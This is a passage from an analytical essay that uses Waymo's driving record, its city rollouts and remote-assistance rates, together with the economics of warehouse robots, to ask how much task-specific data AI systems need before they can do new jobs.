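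Waymo's own estimate is more favourable, at 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes over 271 million driverless miles, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, which helps to keep the number of injuries down.

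### How much driving it took

The LessWrong essay on childhood as pretraining puts a teenager's driving practice at 30 hours. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles come to 13.6 million hours, or about 450,000 times as much. Comparisons like this are common but unfair, because most of Waymo's miles were paid work, which wouldn't count as driving lessons for a human taxi driver.

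The company's figures from October 2018 are a better guide. Its cars had by then driven about 10 million miles on public roads. At the same speed, that is roughly 500,000 hours, still as much practice as 17,000 teenagers get. Waymo (2018) also expected to pass 7 billion simulated miles that month and was adding 10 million a day. Engineers could recreate in the simulator an encounter from the road, make it harder and let the software try again.

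Part of this gap exists because people demand more proof of safety from a driverless-car company than from a teenager. A teenager has to pass a short test, and newly licensed teenagers crash far more often than experienced adults. A company has to show that its system is safe before many people will accept it, and fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a very long time. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly that dangerous would still have about a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. So a company that wanted to prove its cars less deadly than human drivers, using only its record of deaths, would need about as many miles as Waymo has ever driven without a driver, however quickly its system had learned to drive.

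But Sanders's comparison with teenagers still holds after this correction. Half a million hours of practice by October 2018, plus simulation, is far more than anyone needs to learn to drive adequately, even if much of it went on testing. He and Allyn-Feuer supposed that slow feedback caused the delay, but that is less clear. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, before modern deep learning, and early on used separate models to spot pedestrians and read traffic lights, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). As Christiano suspected, better learning methods might have achieved the same result with much less driving.

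A company that started with today's models would provide a cleaner test. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building systems in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that it had tried such systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard on their own, though Axios points out that Waymo has an interest in a standard that favours long experience. Tesla's record can't yet settle the matter, because its cars had driven only 380,000 miles without anyone at the wheel by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网. Human drivers would have had one or two police-reported crashes over that distance, too few for a useful comparison.

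### What a new city requires

Driving in another city is a familiar task in a new place, the easiest kind of novelty for a driverless car. Waymo still prepares for each city. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, explains that the company first maps the streets, and the cars use the map to track their location. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company then compares the system's driving there with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. Waymo says that each city needs fewer adjustments than the last, but gives no numbers.

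In San Diego, the whole process took Waymo just over 11 months. Waymo began driving there on 3 November 2025. It started driverless operation the following July, as Quartz (2026) reports, and let the first members of the public ride in September. Since 14 October, anyone in the city has been able to book a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

The cars spent only part of those eleven months learning San Diego. California's regulator didn't approve the service there until mid-August, and Waymo also had to arrange depots and support staff. Waymo's published timeline doesn't list the learning separately, so it shows only that preparing the driving system took at most eight months. A human taxi driver could move from Los Angeles to San Diego and start work the next morning, using a phone for directions.

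A map differs from a recording of someone driving because it supplies facts about the place, just as a householder tells a plumber where the stop valve is. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls its maps a "prior" and says the car treats them as one more input, which frees its computer to handle changes such as a detour. Some rivals think detailed maps are unnecessary. If they are right, a new city would need even less preparation, but the case for general learning doesn't depend on doing without maps, because nobody expects a general learner to know a street layout it has never seen.

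Driving experience in one city does seem to help in others. A Waymo executive told Fast Company (2025) that a crowd leaving a basketball game in San Francisco isn't very different from a crowd crossing the road from Miami Beach. He expected freeway driving to transfer even better, because freeways vary less from state to state than ordinary streets do. Waymo's rapid expansion is consistent with this, though money and permits also affect how fast a company can expand.

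### When the driving changes

Harder kinds of novelty have needed more preparation. Snow changes how tyres grip, so it resembles a new kind of contact. Quartz reports that Waymo trained its software for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and the New York region before bringing it to Denver. A new model of car is a new body, and Waymo first drives one with a specialist aboard. It was doing so with the Hyundai Ioniq 5 in July 2026, after years of driving other cars. Most people adjust to a hired car in a few minutes and to their first snowfall in a few days, though they may skid at first. But the specialist is there for safety as much as to teach the system, so the practice doesn't prove that the software had much to learn about the Hyundai.

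Unusual road scenes are more like the unseen tasks a household robot would face. Waymo gives the example of a police officer using hand signals to direct cars around a collision. The company uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret such scenes and send hints to the part of the system that drives. Waymo says this helps the car in situations far outside its usual training data. The model is too slow and too poor at spatial reasoning to steer the car, the same weaknesses language models showed when researchers used them to control robots. Waymo therefore relies on general knowledge to interpret a gesture and on driving experience to move the car, and a separate system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

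The company doesn't say how often the hints are right, but the California filings show how often a car needs human help. Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. That is about once every 200 miles, or once in ten hours of driving at 20 miles an hour. Hubbard found the same rate in the previous quarter, so tens of millions of extra miles didn't reduce it. But the service was also returning to freeways after a pause of more than two months and preparing for new territory. Either change could have brought more hard cases and hidden some improvement.

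Waymo (2026) concludes that nothing can replace miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because simulators and human supervisors spare the car situations that it would otherwise have to handle. That is believable, and it supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in one respect, since even after tens of billions of simulated miles the company still has to learn on real roads. A fleet can also collect this experience quickly. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California alone in three months, which would take one car, driving day and night at 20 miles an hour, about 190 years.

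All this evidence concerns one task, driving. Success in new cities would not show that Waymo's system could learn to change a tyre, which Waymo did not design it to do.

### Robots that handle objects for pay

Warehouse and factory owners don't have to file quarterly figures like Waymo's, so much of what outsiders know about commercial robots that handle objects comes from the companies that sell them. A success rate from a company's own laboratory doesn't show how many hours of recordings the robot needed on site, how often a worker has to step in, or how long the robot is out of service when the product or packaging changes, all of which a buyer would want to know.

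Even so, an employer could save money by collecting task-specific data. Suppose a robot packs one item a minute, and a worker earning $20 an hour takes two minutes to fix each failure. At a 60% success rate, the robot fails 24 times an hour, and the worker spends 48 minutes fixing the failures, which costs $16. At 99%, the rate GEN-1 reached with about an hour of practice data per job, the robot fails about once every 100 minutes, and the worker's help costs 40 cents an hour. If the recordings and extra training cost $1,000, the employer recovers this in about 64 hours of packing.

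Collecting data is rarely worth the money for a job that someone needs done once. No householder would pay $1,000 for recordings to make a tap repair more likely to succeed when a plumber would charge less. So businesses have good reason to collect data for repetitive work, even if the robot could do it without the data, and no reason to collect it for most odd jobs. The data companies collect is therefore a poor measure of what their systems need.

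Reliability matters even more where failures do harm. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers do, they would have had about three times as many police-reportable crashes in the insurers' study. Safety alone may justify some of the company's local testing, even in a city where its cars could have driven tolerably on the first day.

### Does every occupation need its own data?

David Hugh-Jones makes a broader case for task-specific data in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), on the blog Wyclif's Dust. He thinks neural networks could in principle do anything people can do, but that the way developers train them has given a misleading picture of progress. Training models to predict the next word improved them at many things at once, because the internet contains text about nearly every subject. Further progress, he argues, depends on reinforcement learning, which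 needs separate tasks with right and wrong answers for each occupation. Texts about plumbing and actuarial science have the same format, but practising the two jobs involves little in common.

He adds that much of the skill in any job is what Polanyi called tacit, and that nobody knows how well such skill carries over. A good lawyer's skill might not help them become a good doctor, and a town planner's skill in Leeds might not even help them plan in Bristol. Because people spend years specialising, he expects AI to do the same, with developers working through one field after another in "a slow grind". He suggests separating "cognitive AGI", which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person.

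That distinction is useful because a system could be the first kind for years before it became the second. But his examples differ a great deal. Moving from Leeds to Bristol is like moving a driverless car from Los Angeles to San Diego, and Waymo's expansion suggests that a system can keep most of its skill in such a move. Moving from law to medicine is more like moving from driving to cooking, and the driving record offers no evidence about that. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always need data for each new task. Yuan and colleagues rewarded a language model for combining some pairs of functions, and it got better at combining pairs it had never practised.

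An online discussion about the pace of AI progress used a similar example, an AI system running a restaurant. One participant said that people who expect AGI to come from language models tend to imagine a research project that collects emails and files from successful restaurants, or builds a simulated restaurant for the system to practise in. Human owners don't learn the trade this way. Such a project can be slow and expensive, and it is impossible if nobody has kept the right records.

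The other participant replied that people would also benefit from building practice material for hard tasks, and would do more of it if they could learn a skill once and copy it. He expected an AGI to manage a restaurant without practising in a simulated one, but thought the simulation might still improve its performance enough to be worth building. The arithmetic supports his view, since a $10 million simulation would cost $100 per restaurant if 100,000 restaurants used the result, whereas a person opening a single restaurant could not justify the full cost.

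His reply explains why a developer might collect data that a system doesn't need, but it doesn't show that any existing system could do without that data. To find out, someone would have to withhold the data and let the system try. An owner could put the system in charge of a new restaurant with an unfamiliar menu for a few months, give it the same introduction as a newly hired manager, and compare the restaurant's accounts with those of restaurants run by human beginners. For physical work, the most informative trials would use jobs too rare for anyone to have recorded, such as freeing the seized shutter of an old shop, because a robot that succeeded would have relied almost entirely on general experience.
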